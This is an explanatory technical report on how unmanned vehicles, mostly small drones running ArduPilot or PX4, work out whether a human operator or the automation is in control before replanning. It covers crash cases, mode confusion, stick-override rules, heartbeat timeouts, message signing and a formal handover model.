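# Checking whether a human operator is in control before an unmanned vehicle changes its plan

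## Why an automated planner must know who is in control

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a vessel with nobody aboard to steer it. It usually takes commands from both an operator, the human who can command it on site or from a control station, and automation, the software that plans for the vehicle and steers it without operator input. Much of this software can also replan, which means that it computes a new plan during a mission and replaces the current one. If the operator has taken over the steering in the meantime, the new plan and the operator's commands can conflict. Engineers therefore want the software to check who is in control before it changes the plan, and evidence that the check works. Most of the published work concerns small uncrewed aircraft.

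*Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes the crash of one of the team's own drones, a vertical take-off model that rises and lands on lifting rotors and cruises on fixed wings. The pilot was flying it manually in fixed-wing flight when the system unexpectedly raised a critical low-battery alert. The pilot switched to hover to land immediately, but the low battery had also triggered a failsafe, a preset autopilot response to a fault or limit. This drone's failsafe was to return to launch, so it began to climb. The pilot switched back to hover, which overrode the return, but the drone now had to land from a much greater height. During the landing the lifting motors failed, and the drone hit the ground and broke its nose.

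Cleland-Huang and colleagues think the battery probably caused the motor failure. They also infer that the drone would probably have landed safely at the first attempt if its configuration had prevented the conflict. They built and flew the aircraft themselves, and their account includes no voltage readings that would let a reader test either judgement. A battery weak enough to stop the motors late in a long descent might have stopped them in a short one too. Still, the pilot had already chosen to land without the climb and longer descent, which used energy the aircraft could not spare.

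The mode names match those of ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. ArduPilot's *Flying a QuadPlane* explains how this type of aircraft responds to such switches. When it switches from fast forward flight to hover, the lifting motors start immediately and hold the current height, the forward motor stops, and the aircraft coasts until drag brings it to rest. When it switches from hover to return to launch, it generally goes back to fixed-wing flight, and the lifting motors help until it has enough speed. If the drone behaved as documented, each reversal of the plan also switched it between hovering and fixed-wing flight.

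A better preset might have avoided this. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* lists several battery actions to choose from before the flight, including only a warning, a return to launch and a vertical landing on the spot. If the vertical landing had been selected, the autopilot would have done what the pilot was trying to do. *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) applies the same logic to a drone that flies without a pilot. In simulated flights, a low battery sent the drone back to its charging pad, and a critically low one made it land where it was because the return had become too dangerous.

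But landing on the spot can be just as wrong. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a drone is filming a riverbank. Sunlight reflecting off the water disturbs its sensors, the altitude readings jump, and a land-in-place failsafe starts to lower the drone into the river. The operator orders a climb, but the automation then resumes and the cycle can repeat. No single preset suits both the empty battery and the river. In each case the operator had made a suitable decision, and the failsafe ran without taking it into account.

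### The parts of the vehicle and the paths of a command

The flight controller is the onboard computer that reads the sensors and drives the motors. It runs autopilot software such as ArduPilot or PX4. Both are open source, and PX4 also supports ground and underwater vehicles. Many vehicles also carry a companion computer, which provides higher-level command and control, according to PX4's *Basic Concepts*. This computer is well suited to running the onboard planner. In Drone Response, the emergency-response system that Cleland-Huang's group built for teams of drones, the planner is a program called the Onboard Autonomous Pilot.

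The operator watches the vehicle and edits its mission from a control station on the ground. A data link, usually a telemetry radio, connects the station to the vehicle. Many operators also have a hand-held radio controller, which sends the positions of its sticks and switches to a receiver on the vehicle. PX4 does not need this controller for autonomous flight, but Drone Response keeps one as a backup for emergencies and for manoeuvres that its planner cannot yet perform.

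The operator's commands can reach the vehicle with or without passing through the planner. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) describes how signals from the hand-held controller go to the flight controller, which turns them into throttle and attitude commands or a change of mode. The operator can take control from the automation, which is called a takeover, by flipping a switch on the hand-held controller. A planner on the companion computer can then keep computing routes for a vehicle it no longer steers, unless it reads the flight controller's mode and stops.

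Drone Response guarantees that an operator's command from the control station is delivered exactly once, but it doesn't guarantee delivery of the status messages that the vehicle sends to the ground. A command can therefore reach the vehicle even though the operator may have based it on incomplete information.

Drone Response has default failsafes in the flight controller, a layer below the onboard planner, such as returning to launch or landing when the battery runs critically low. The planner handles more elaborate adaptations. Either layer can change what the vehicle does next, and the crash came from the simpler one, the flight controller.

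### Modes, states and plans

According to PX4's *Flight Modes*, a mode determines how the autopilot responds to user input and controls the vehicle's movement. PX4's *Flight Modes (Fixed-Wing)* divides modes into manual ones, in which a human flies with varying help from the autopilot, and autonomous ones, in which the autopilot has full control. Some modes defer control to an external system, such as a planner on a companion computer.

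The mode is separate from the stage of the flight. Chambers and colleagues give each drone exactly one mode and one life-cycle state, such as taking off, flying or landing. They specify both before testing a human action, because its effect can depend on the circumstances. In three of their simulated tests, the pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed immediately, as it should have, another returned to its launch point, and the third crashed after a control conflict with the autonomous pilot.

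A state machine is a set of states and the events that move a system from one to another. The planner in Drone Response builds its state machine from a mission file it receives before the flight. In the take-off state, the drone climbs until its sensors report the planned altitude. That event moves it to the next state, flying between waypoints. In a search state, the event might be the vision software classifying a camera image as a person, after which the drone may start to track that person.

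The plan is the sequence of tasks and the route that the vehicle is currently set to follow. Replanning can range from a change of speed within a task to a new task. A failsafe computes very little, because someone chose its action before take-off, but it also replaces the current plan mid-flight. For an operator whose hands are on the sticks, this has much the same effect as replanning.

ArduPilot already makes some failsafes depend on the mode. When a hovering aircraft of this type loses its radio signal, it lands vertically by default. In most manual fixed-wing modes, it circles for a while by default and then returns to launch. The same documentation gives no such table of exceptions for the battery actions, and no rule checked the mode before the low battery triggered the climb.

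### The MAPE-K loop and the human in it

Designers of self-adapting software commonly describe replanning as a loop of four phases, which Kephart and Chess set out in 2003. The software monitors its sensors and its own running programs, then analyzes the data against goals and safety limits to determine whether something has to change. If so, it plans the change and executes it. All four phases use a shared knowledge base, the K in the loop's usual name, MAPE-K. The knowledge base consists of runtime models, which are data structures that the software updates as the vehicle and its surroundings change.

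The crash fits this scheme closely. The autopilot measured the battery (monitoring), classed the level as critical (analysis), chose to return to launch (planning) and changed mode (execution). Meanwhile, the pilot heard the alert, judged the danger, chose to land and flipped a switch. Both loops produced defensible decisions, but the shared knowledge evidently held no record of the pilot's decision that could have stopped the autopilot from carrying out its own.

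*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) points out that MAPE-K feedback loops are meant to remove humans from the loop, and cites a literature review that found hardly any human factors in existing runtime models. The paper extends MAPE-K to give the human a place in every phase.

During monitoring, the software also records the operator's goals, commands and response times, from which it can estimate workload. Its data sources include screens, radio controllers and possibly eye-trackers.

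During analysis, the human contributes a judgement. An operator who watches the aircraft itself can quickly interrupt the loop. One who works from a screen is slower because the data arrive late and take time to interpret. A static snapshot can be out of date within seconds or even milliseconds, so operators often act on a situation that has already passed.

During planning, the operator may change the mission's goals, revise the plan or take manual control. Two competing plans can arise at this stage, a conflict the group also sees in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. During execution, the human and the machine carry out their plans, sometimes in close coordination and sometimes on separate tasks.

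The knowledge base has to hold models that serve both the operator and the automated system. One model in Drone Response tracks which actions are available to the operator and enables or disables the on-screen buttons to match. For instance, an operator can request the video stream while a drone searches, but not while it flies home with its cameras off to save power.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues give an example of the exchange working. A drone detects fog, flies lower and slower, and publishes a message explaining the change. The operator sees the message on the screen, knows that a storm is approaching, and orders the original speed but leaves the new altitude alone. The drone adapts again. The automation replanned first and the human corrected half of the result, which did no harm because a few seconds' delay didn't matter.

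A failing battery leaves less time to settle who is in control. The same group suggests that a vision system should ask its operator for a decision no more than once every ten seconds, to leave time for an answer. When the operator and the planner compete for control, however, flight-mode commands need to go out less than half a second apart. An operator cannot react quickly enough to win control at that pace. The group planned a component to detect and resolve such conflicts, but as of 2024 had not yet built it into the full system.

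### Four ways to divide the decisions

In a human-in-the-loop system, the machine waits for a human to make the decisions at key points. In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine acts by itself while a human supervises and decides when to intervene.

Human-machine teaming goes further. The human and the machine can each act alone, but they ask each other for help and make some decisions together. Researchers disagree about how much autonomy the term implies. Cleland-Huang's group expects the machines to be able to operate fully autonomously, while *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), rates the autonomy in human-machine teaming as only low to medium. The survey lists human-autonomy teaming as a separate concept and rates its autonomy as high.

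In mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the automation may start a handover, which transfers control from one to the other. Drone Response uses a similar arrangement for single decisions. When a drone's detection of a victim is uncertain, it requests confirmation from the operator. If the operator does not answer within a set time, responsibility for the decision returns to the drone. The operator can also step in without a request.

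These labels describe how a system is designed. They don't identify who is steering when a new plan is ready, which is the one fact the planner needs. The vehicle's mode can be misleading too. In spring 2023, a drone belonging to Chambers and colleagues crossed its geofence, a virtual boundary, for which the pilot had set no action. It switched to a stabilised mode in which it responded to the throttle stick, which happened to be just above neutral. The drone flew off course and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400, while the pilot, who had lost track of its path, failed to act in time. The mode implied that a human was flying the drone, although in practice nobody was.

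Even an incoming command is weak evidence that an operator is in control. In *Could not land!*, a thread on ArduPilot's user forum, a pilot describes a plane that kept switching back to return to launch until he forced it into the ground. He blamed the battery failsafe, but another user read the log and traced the problem to a radio channel. The pilot had assigned the return command to that channel and later put a signal-strength reading on it too. Whenever the reading crossed a threshold, the autopilot treated it as a command from the operator.

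ArduPilot warns of a similar problem. Some receivers can send preset stick positions after they lose the radio link, and in one configuration the autopilot accepts these as valid input. If the link drops while a battery failsafe is landing a distant aircraft, the preset values can cancel the landing and cause a crash. The vehicle would then have abandoned a sound plan because it mistook the preset values for commands from an operator who was no longer connected.

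A planner would therefore be unsafe if it always yielded to the operator's channel or if it never did. Software knows who is in control if it keeps a current, correct record of this and reads that record before acting. What must be true, and known to the vehicle, before it may change its own plan?

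## What control status is and how a vehicle determines it

Control status is the record of who controls the vehicle, or one of its functions, at a given moment. Here, someone controls a function if the vehicle is carrying out their inputs. A planner needs this information before it changes the plan. Designers easily mistake authority, responsibility, or attention for control. Authority is the right to take control or overrule the other party, whether or not anyone is using it. Responsibility is the duty to make a decision. Attention means following the situation closely enough to act.

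A single flag describes control status well enough on an ordinary manual flight, where one person holds the sticks, has the right to use them, makes the decisions and watches the aircraft. It fails in less ordinary situations, which is often when a vehicle replans.

### Hard cases

Responsibility for a decision can pass between a vehicle and its operator without changing which of them steers. In Drone Response, the decision about a possible victim passes to the operator, and returns to the drone if the operator doesn't answer, while the automation does all the flying. Software that logged this as a handover of control would be wrong, because the operator was never steering.

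A stick can move without anyone intending it. On ArduPilot's user forum, C17AMooseLoad, who flies with video goggles, describes leaving a drone in loiter mode, in which it holds its position unless a stick moves, and then taking off the goggles to walk somewhere else. If something bumped the sticks, or pressed on them in a bag, the drone moved. The pilot was in control by the narrow definition, because the pilot's inputs moved the drone, but was not watching it and had not decided to move it. Another user suggested guided mode, in which the drone takes its targets from the control station and ignores the sticks. The pilot preferred brake mode, which also ignores the sticks but doesn't change how the failsafes behave. In either mode, the pilot can still take over again with the mode switch.

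An operator may also have both hands on the controls while reading a map. Centred sticks send the vehicle the same input whether the pilot is satisfied with the aircraft's path or has forgotten about it. The pilot of the drone that crossed its geofence and climbed to 734 feet was connected the whole time.

An operator may control only part of a vehicle, such as where its camera points. A multicopter can fly in one direction while facing another, so different controllers can set its heading and its path. In ArduPilot's *Auto Mode*, the aircraft follows its mission and ignores the pilot's roll, pitch and throttle, but it still responds to the yaw stick, which turns the nose. A pilot can use this to aim a camera fixed to the frame. PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* describes an optional setting with the same effect. Underwater vehicles divide control more finely. According to ArduPilot's *Pilot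 Control*, a pilot in guided mode can tilt and turn the vehicle in some configurations, while the vehicle ignores inputs for moving forward and sideways.

Control status therefore needs an entry for each function. A planner could reroute the multicopter without disturbing the person aiming the camera with the yaw stick. If the new plan also turned the nose towards the next waypoint, it would override that person's control in the middle of a shot.

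When a radio link fails during manual flight, nobody is in control for a short period. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the vehicle keeps flying on the operator's last known stick position until a timeout expires. The operator is probably attentive and certainly has authority but cannot affect the vehicle, and the automation has not taken over. To record this period correctly, a system needs a third value besides "human" and "automation", either "nobody" or "unknown".

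### Mode confusion

In the last hard case, the operator believes the autopilot is off when it is on. This is mode confusion, a mismatch between the system's actual mode and the mode the operator believes it is in.

Under PX4's rules, a careful pilot could wrongly believe they have taken control. During a mission, moving a stick normally hands a multicopter to the pilot. When a failsafe triggers, the aircraft by default first holds its position for a set delay so the pilot has time to notice and override the failsafe. During this delay, however, PX4 doesn't count stick movement as an override, and in most cases the pilot has to change modes instead. If the pilot pushes a stick out of habit and lets go, the aircraft hovers, just as it would after a successful takeover. When the delay ends, the aircraft flies home or lands, and the pilot has to work out why it is moving by itself.

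On ArduPilot, the confusion can begin when a lost link comes back. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* gives the example of a copter that was in loiter mode when it lost contact and switched to return to launch. The copter stays in return mode after contact resumes, even though the pilot's switch, the only sign of the mode that the pilot can check by touch, is still at loiter. To regain control, the pilot has to move the switch to another position and back.

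In *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a fixed-wing pilot approves of this design because control does not come back suddenly at an unknown time. The continued return also alerts a pilot who missed the loss of signal. The pilot in the thread had trusted the rule enough to fly a plane out over the ocean until its signal dropped, and the plane returned.

But the rule for planes has an exception. If the pilot moves the mode switch while the link is down, the plane enters the newly selected mode once the signal returns, according to ArduPilot. The same pilot reports discovering that moving a switch during the failsafe changes what happens on recovery, in a post that also describes writing off a new plane. Under the exception, the plane follows the pilot's last selection, but it changes mode at a moment the pilot cannot predict. This pilot had liked the original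 rule because it avoided such unpredictable changes.

Mode confusion can also occur when the operator expects more from the autopilot than it is providing. If a multicopter loses its position estimate in a manual mode that depends on one, PX4 switches it to a mode that holds only altitude or, if the height estimate is also lost, to one that only keeps the aircraft stable. A pilot who has let go of the sticks may expect the aircraft to stay in place, but it drifts. A planner would correctly read "manual" both before and after the switch.

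An accurate record therefore does not prevent mode confusion unless the operator can see it too. One PX4 setting deliberately shows the operator less. If the aircraft loses manual control in a manual mode, it switches to hold as if the user had commanded it, with no failsafe state and no alarming notification. The setting is meant for operations where such switches are expected, such as flying several drones from one control station, so alarms would be a nuisance. A planner on such a drone needs another source of information to tell whether the operator chose to hold or lost contact.

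### Evidence from the flight mode

A vehicle can't observe control status directly, so it has to infer it. If it wrongly infers that a human is in control, the planner waits for someone who isn't steering. This is worst when waiting is dangerous, as with an almost empty battery. If it wrongly infers that the automation is in control, the planner can change course while a pilot is steering. This is worst close to the ground or to people, and when the pilot is reacting to something the sensors have missed.

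The flight mode is the easiest evidence to obtain. PX4 and ArduPilot exchange messages with control stations and companion computers in a common format called MAVLink. Each component regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is present and responding. The flight controller's heartbeat also includes its mode. The meaning of one mode field depends on the autopilot, as MAVLink's description of its common messages explains, so the planner must know which autopilot sent the heartbeat.

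The mode wrongly indicates that a human is in control whenever the vehicle stays in a manual mode after the pilot's connection is lost. Some cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions after they lose the signal, so the autopilot cannot detect that the pilot has lost control, according to ArduPilot. The receiver should preferably stop sending altogether, or else drop the throttle signal below its normal range. For example, if a controller's lowest throttle setting is a pulse of 1,000 microseconds, a pulse of 990 could signal the loss.

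A third method, which ArduPilot strongly advises against, is to set the receiver to select return to launch when it loses the signal. The aircraft does come home, but the autopilot receives only a mode change, as if the pilot had moved the switch, so it cannot detect that the link has failed. Like preset stick positions, this mode change can override a battery failsafe and lead to a crash.

A manual mode also doesn't identify which human is flying. PX4's *Manual Control* describes how a vehicle chooses between a hand-held radio and joysticks connected through the control station. With a single source, the vehicle locks to the first valid one until it restarts. With several, a setting determines whether it keeps the first, switches to another when the current one fails, or follows a ranking. If the radio ranks highest, it takes over as soon as its signal becomes valid. If it fails, the joystick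 takes over, and the vehicle triggers no failsafe while a fallback is available. Control could pass from a pilot in the field to a joystick on an unattended desk without a change of mode. The record should therefore include both the mode and the input source.

A false "automation in control" status comes from modes that accept some human input, such as the yaw stick during a mission. The operator then loses a camera angle. The error becomes serious just after a takeover, if the planner is still using the previous heartbeat. Apart from that brief delay, a false "human in control" status is the worse error for this kind of evidence, because it can leave a moving vehicle with neither a pilot nor a planner.

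### Evidence from the sticks

A vehicle can also treat stick movement as a takeover. PX4 does this by default for multicopters and hovering vertical take-off aircraft, unless an active failsafe prevents it. The aircraft switches to Position mode, or to Altitude mode if it has no position estimate.

PX4 version 1.18 changed what counts as stick movement. Earlier versions compared how far the pilot had pushed the stick with a threshold, whereas 1.18 measures how fast the stick moves. PX4's release notes list this as a breaking change because it can make existing configurations behave differently. The default threshold is one unit of normalised stick travel per second. According to PX4, moving a stick by half its travel in about half a second is enough to reach that threshold. A stick held still no longer counts as movement, however far the pilot has pushed it.

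This rule handles the stick in the bag better than the old rule does, as long as the pressure builds slowly or stays constant. But a sharp knock moves the stick fast and may count as a takeover that nobody intended. The rule can also miss a real takeover. If a pilot eases the stick to its limit over two seconds, it moves at no more than half the default speed, and the aircraft continues its mission. Cautious pilots are the most likely to move a stick this way.

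For most multicopters at a safe height, missing an operator's takeover is worse than mistakenly detecting one. A false detection interrupts the mission, but once the sticks are back in the centre, the aircraft hovers and someone can restart the mission. A missed takeover next to a wall or a crowd can cause harm that can't be undone. False detections are more serious when nobody is watching, because an aircraft that hovers unnoticed uses up the battery it needs to get home. The operator can make the override more or less sensitive, or disable it.

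In PX4, an operator can use the yaw stick to adjust the vehicle's heading and steer the camera during a mission only if stick override is off. If it is on, the same movement could count as taking control and end the mission.

In ArduPilot's Auto mode, the pilot must deliberately move the mode switch to a mode such as stabilise or loiter to regain control. The roll and pitch sticks do nothing until then, so knocking them by accident cannot end the mission, but a startled pilot who grabs them gets no response. In *Stick mixing while in Guided Mode*, a forum user with an indoor drone asks whether the sticks can override the automation before the drone hits a wall. A respondent recommends switching to a mode that holds altitude, or writing a script that does so when the sticks leave their central zone. The user objects that the drone might drift in the suggested mode, which would be more dangerous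 indoors. The response suggests that ArduPilot has no built-in equivalent of PX4's override for Guided mode, though one forum reply is weak evidence.

These rules also change between versions. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, which covers flight under an external controller, describes manual control as disabled except for changing modes. But the release notes for version 1.18 state that the new stick override also applies to offboard flight. If both are accurate for their versions, a stick movement that the vehicle ignored before an update can give the operator control after it. A planner written for the old behaviour would not account for this.

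### Evidence from requests and acknowledgements

An explicit request for control leaves less to interpretation. In one older MAVLink exchange, a control station sends a message to request or release control of a vehicle, and the vehicle accepts or refuses. The vehicle can refuse because the password is wrong, because it does not support the encryption method, or because it is already under control. An accepted request shows the planner which station took control and when. Transfers between control stations also involve a separate status message.

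A request records what an operator wanted at the time, and it doesn't expire by itself. If an operator obtains control and then leaves, or their link fails before the release message gets through, the record still lists them as the controller. This false entry blocks the planner, and it may also cause the vehicle to refuse a colleague's request for control. Such entries become more likely as missions get longer.

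A false "automation in control" status occurs in emergencies. A pilot who sees the aircraft heading for a tree uses the switch on the hand-held controller, which sends no request through the control station. If the planner checks only for formal requests, it will keep replanning in conflict with a pilot who is already flying. This is the more dangerous of the two errors because it occurs when there is least time to correct it. The planner can use requests to determine who intends to fly, but it must also monitor the controls themselves.

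### Evidence from heartbeats and lost links

If the time since the last heartbeat arrived exceeds a timeout, the vehicle treats the sender as lost. QGroundControl, a widely used control station program, lets the operator of an ArduPilot copter or ground rover set how long the vehicle may go without the station's heartbeat before it reacts.

A recent heartbeat shows only that the station's software is running. Heartbeats continue when the operator steps away, so a planner that treated them as evidence of human control would wait for someone who wasn't there. A missing heartbeat also doesn't prove that nobody is in control, because the telemetry link may fail while the pilot is flying with a hand-held controller on a separate radio. A planner that then took control would be acting against the pilot. ArduPilot has an option for this case that lets a copter continue under pilot control when it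 loses contact with the ground station.

The pilot of an ArduPilot underwater vehicle may steer with a joystick through the control station, with a radio controller, or with both. ArduPilot's *Pilot Control Failsafe* warns that if the radio failsafe is on, only the loss of the radio triggers a failsafe, even if the station's control messages stop. A pilot steering by joystick can therefore lose control of the vehicle without triggering a failsafe. Each link needs its own timer, and the vehicle should check the timer for the link the operator is using.

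The length of the timeout sets the balance between the two errors. PX4 requires an external controller to send a message twice a second to show that it is still running. A single lost message leaves a gap of one second, so a shorter timeout would cause ordinary interference to be treated as a failure. A longer timeout leaves the vehicle flying on old commands for longer, and at 15 metres per second it travels another 15 metres for each extra second.

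For manual flight, PX4 partly avoids this compromise by using two timers. The first sets how long the vehicle waits before treating manual control as lost. It must be short because the vehicle flies on the last stick position until it expires. The second sets how long the vehicle then holds its position before it returns or lands. On long-range flights, where brief interruptions are common, the operator can lengthen the second timer without changing the first. The vehicle then still detects the loss quickly but gives the operator more time to reconnect.

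Wrongly reporting that a human is in control is worse in manual flight, because the vehicle is still acting on old input. Losing radio contact during an autonomous mission doesn't change who is steering, but it leaves the operator with the authority to step in and no means of doing so. ArduPilot and PX4 both let users treat these situations differently. ArduPilot can be set to continue a mission, a guided flight or a landing after losing radio contact, and PX4 can be set to ignore the loss in modes the user selects.

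A timer cannot determine why an operator's signal has stopped. ArduPilot's radio failsafe responds the same way whether the operator switches off the controller, the vehicle flies out of range, or a wire breaks between the receiver and the autopilot. The operator gave up control on purpose only in the first case.

### Estimates of availability

None of this evidence shows whether the operator could respond to a question. Cleland-Huang and colleagues try to estimate this with a score they call WAFOS, for workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors. Questionnaires are impractical during a flight, and most operators would dislike having their heart rate measured. The software therefore relies on indirect signs: how many drones and alerts are on the operator's screens, and how long the operator takes to answer. It does not keep the data to build up a profile of anyone. In simplified notation,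 the formula is:

W = w₁N + Σⱼ [ 0.7^(i−j) × (w₂Lⱼ + w₃Mⱼ + w₄Hⱼ) + w₅Dⱼ ]

Here i is the current time step, and the sum runs over every step j in a recent window ending at i. N is the largest number of drones in the air during the window. Lⱼ, Mⱼ and Hⱼ are the numbers of low-, medium- and high-criticality alerts at step j. Dⱼ is the total time the operator took to answer the alerts from step j that required or allowed an answer. If an alert is still open, the software calculates Dⱼ as if the answer will come in the next step.

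The example weights, from w₁ to w₅, are 4, 1, 2, 3 and 1. A drone adds 4 points for as long as it counts towards N. A highly critical alert adds 3 points when it appears, but only about half a point five steps later, because its weight shrinks by 30 per cent at each step. The points for a slow answer do not shrink, so an answer that took six steps adds 6 points until the alert drops out of the window.

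Cleland-Huang and colleagues apply the formula to one operator over eleven time units and obtain a score of 34.135. When a drone's battery falls to 15 per cent, the operator tells it to return and approves the launch of a replacement. A third drone asks for confirmation of a victim, gets no answer in the allotted time and decides to track the person by itself. In the accompanying text, Cleland-Huang and colleagues still count three responses from the operator, so it is unclear how the missed request entered the calculation.

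One suggested threshold is a score of 60. Above it, a drone could increase its own autonomy and replace its requests for input with alerts that need no reply, although the operator could still intervene. How long a drone waits for an answer can also depend on the score. With the example weights, an operator with one drone and no alerts would score 4, and sixteen drones in the air would exceed the threshold even without alerts.

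The group derived the model from its earlier analysis of stressors and from many hours of flying several drones at once. But it states that it has not validated the model in human studies and that suitable thresholds are still an open question. The value of 34.135 therefore only illustrates the calculation and can't establish that this operator was coping.

Even a validated score would measure whether the operator is available, not whether the operator is in control. An operator might take over one drone by hand in an emergency while alerts from the others pile up on the screen. The operator's slow answers raise the score, so the software treats the operator as too busy for questions, which may well be correct. But if the planner also treated the hand-flown drone as free to replan, it would override the one person who was certainly in control. An operator who has dozed off during a quiet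 flight gets a low score and appears to be available, at least until an alert goes unanswered. Shared screens make the operator's status even harder to determine, since two people may be handling the alerts on a screen, or neither may be.

If the drone overestimates the operator's availability when it needs help with a decision, it loses time waiting, which matters most when a person is drowning. If it underestimates availability, it decides without someone who could have corrected it, which is worse when the decision is hard to reverse. The software can use the score to choose between asking and acting alone, but should store it in a separate field from control status.

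### Authenticating a claim to control

All of this evidence depends on the messages coming from their apparent senders. If the planner yielded to a claim of control from anyone, a station configured for the wrong aircraft or a person with no role in the flight could halt a safe plan. The vehicle must therefore authenticate the claim, which means checking that the sender is who it claims to be, and also check that this sender is entitled to control.

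MAVLink's older control request can include a password of up to 25 characters, sent as plain text or encrypted. Another MAVLink message identifies a system by a key. According to MAVLink's description, sending the key safely requires an encrypted channel.

Message signing avoids sending the secret. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and sends the code with it. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the computation and compares the two codes. A match shows that the sender had the key and that nobody altered the message on the way. If the signed data include a time or a counter, the receiver can also reject an old message that arrives again.

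Signing a message identifies the holder of a key, so a vehicle can't use it to distinguish two stations that share a key or two people who share a station. Signing also doesn't hide the message's content, ensure that it arrives, or show whether the person at the station is paying attention or has the right to take control. That right has to come from a separate list of who may control which vehicle.

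MAVLink signing also does not cover every source of manual commands. Joystick commands reach PX4 as MAVLink messages, but a hand-held radio uses its own transmitter and receiver, which MAVLink signatures do not protect. A vehicle could therefore verify every message from its control station and still accept stick movements from a radio it has no comparable way to check.

In PX4 version 1.18, signing is active only if the vehicle's memory card holds a valid key, so a vehicle can support signing without using it. According to PX4's release notes, the vehicle also rejects the command that sets up signing while it is armed (its motors are enabled). The keys must therefore be in place before take-off. If an operator tries to take over mid-flight from a station that lacks the right key, a vehicle that requires signatures will ignore the request and continue to record the automation as in control,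 even if the operator is entitled to take over.

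## Formal rules for handover between operator and automation

A vehicle that has authenticated a claim to control still needs a rule for how to respond. Control could pass immediately, pass only if the other side agrees, or stay where it is. The rule must also cover what happens when nobody answers, because links fail and operators look away.

### A handover as a state machine

A handover can be modeled as a state machine like the one Drone Response uses for its missions. The simplest version has a stable state in which the operator is in control, another in which the automation is in control, and a pending state for each direction of transfer. A request moves the system into a pending state, and a refusal returns it to the state it came from. A timeout usually does the same, although a designer can instead treat silence as consent. After an acceptance, the system stays in the pending state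 until the vehicle is following the new controller's inputs. It then enters the other stable state, which completes the handover.

Acceptance and completion have to be separate events because something can go wrong between them. Suppose an operator requests control from a ground station and the automation accepts, but the joystick is unplugged. If the control record changed on acceptance, the planner would stop working even though the operator could not steer. The record should therefore change on completion, and the previous controller should keep steering until then. The same states can describe a transfer between two control stations.

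The timeout needs to be much longer when a person has to answer than when software does, because software can reply in milliseconds. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite research in which drivers of automated cars took up to 15 seconds to resume control in urgent situations. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second covers 225 metres in that time. Without time pressure, drivers took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer. According to the same research, engineers should not design for the average driver, because some people react far more slowly than most. A timeout set at the median response time would be too short for half of drivers.

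### Three rules and an unanswered request

One rule lets the operator take control at will. PX4's stick override and ArduPilot's mode switch both work this way in normal flight. The automation doesn't have to confirm the takeover, so a frozen planner can't block it. But the automation can't take control on its own. If the operator faints at the sticks, they formally remain in control, and the failsafe for a lost radio link doesn't trigger because the hand-held controller is still transmitting. If the automation reaches its limits and the operator doesn't answer its request for help, it remains in control of a situation it can't handle and needs a fallback, such as hovering or landing.

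If both sides must agree to a handover, an unanswered request changes nothing. This prevents an accidentally knocked control stick from ending a mission, and it stops the automation from giving control to an operator who has walked away. But it also means that neither side can take control when the other can't respond, for example because the planner has frozen or the operator is unconscious. Treating silence as consent removes this deadlock, but it lets either side take control by waiting whenever the other doesn't respond.

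*MOSAIC* (2026) describes a robot team in which some individual decisions similarly depend on the operator. At selected points of interest, a robot suspends its mission-level autonomy and waits for the operator to suggest where to take a measurement. A robot on the ground can usually wait without trouble, but a hovering drone drains its battery, so it would need a timeout and a safe action to take when the timeout expires.

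If a rule lets either side take control, neither has to wait for the other to respond. The automation can take over when the operator is unconscious or the link has failed, and the operator can take over when the planner has frozen. But when both are working and disagree, each can undo what the other has just done.

A system can also use different rules for each direction of handover. For example, the operator might take control at will but hand it back only if the automation confirms that it is ready. Whether the automation should ever be able to block a takeover is a separate safety question.

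### A model in which a takeover can fail

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) calculate when to hand over control. Their model divides time into steps. At each step, the control state is H if the human is in control or A if the automation is. Each side either acts, by requesting or attempting a handover, or stays idle.

While the human is in control, control passes to the automation only if both sides act. In every other case the human keeps it.

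When the automation is in control, it keeps control if the human stays idle. If both act, the human always takes over. If only the human acts, the human takes over with probability p, and otherwise the automation keeps control.

The automation therefore cannot seize control or hand it to an operator who doesn't respond. The model is simpler than the state machine above because it uses "idle" for both a refusal and a lack of response. It has no timeout, and every successful handover is complete by the next step.

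Both sides try to minimise the same total cost. Part of it comes from how well the vehicle flies. The rest comes from switching: the human pays h for each attempt or request, which stands for the effort and risk of changing over, and the automation pays a. Let Vᴴ be the expected future cost if the human controls the vehicle from the next step, and Vᴬ the expected future cost if the automation does. While the automation is in control, the possible choices cost:

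| | Automation idle | Automation requests a handover |
|---|---|---|
| **Human idle** | Vᴬ | Vᴬ + a |
| **Human attempts a takeover** | pVᴴ + (1 − p)Vᴬ + h | Vᴴ + h + a |

The human loses h even if the attempt fails. The top right entry can never be better than the top left one, because the automation loses utility by making a request that changes nothing. The remaining outcomes are continued automated control, a takeover by the human alone (an override) and an agreed handover.

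Suppose automated control would cost 3 more than human control, and each side's switching cost is 2. Only the difference matters, so we can set Vᴴ to 0 and Vᴬ to 3. If p is 0.8, staying costs 3, an agreed handover costs 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and an override costs 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 2 = 2.6, so the override is the best choice. If p falls to 0.4, the override costs 0.6 × 3 + 2 = 3.8 and the other costs don't change, so staying becomes the best choice, even though the human would fly better.

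### Where the thresholds go wrong

Banik and Hovakimyan use the table to derive thresholds for the difference d = Vᴬ − Vᴴ. The automation keeps control if d is below h/p. The human overrides if d is between h/p and a/(1 − p). Otherwise the two sides agree on a handover. In the example with p = 0.8, the thresholds are 2.5 and 10, so a difference of 3 correctly leads to an override.

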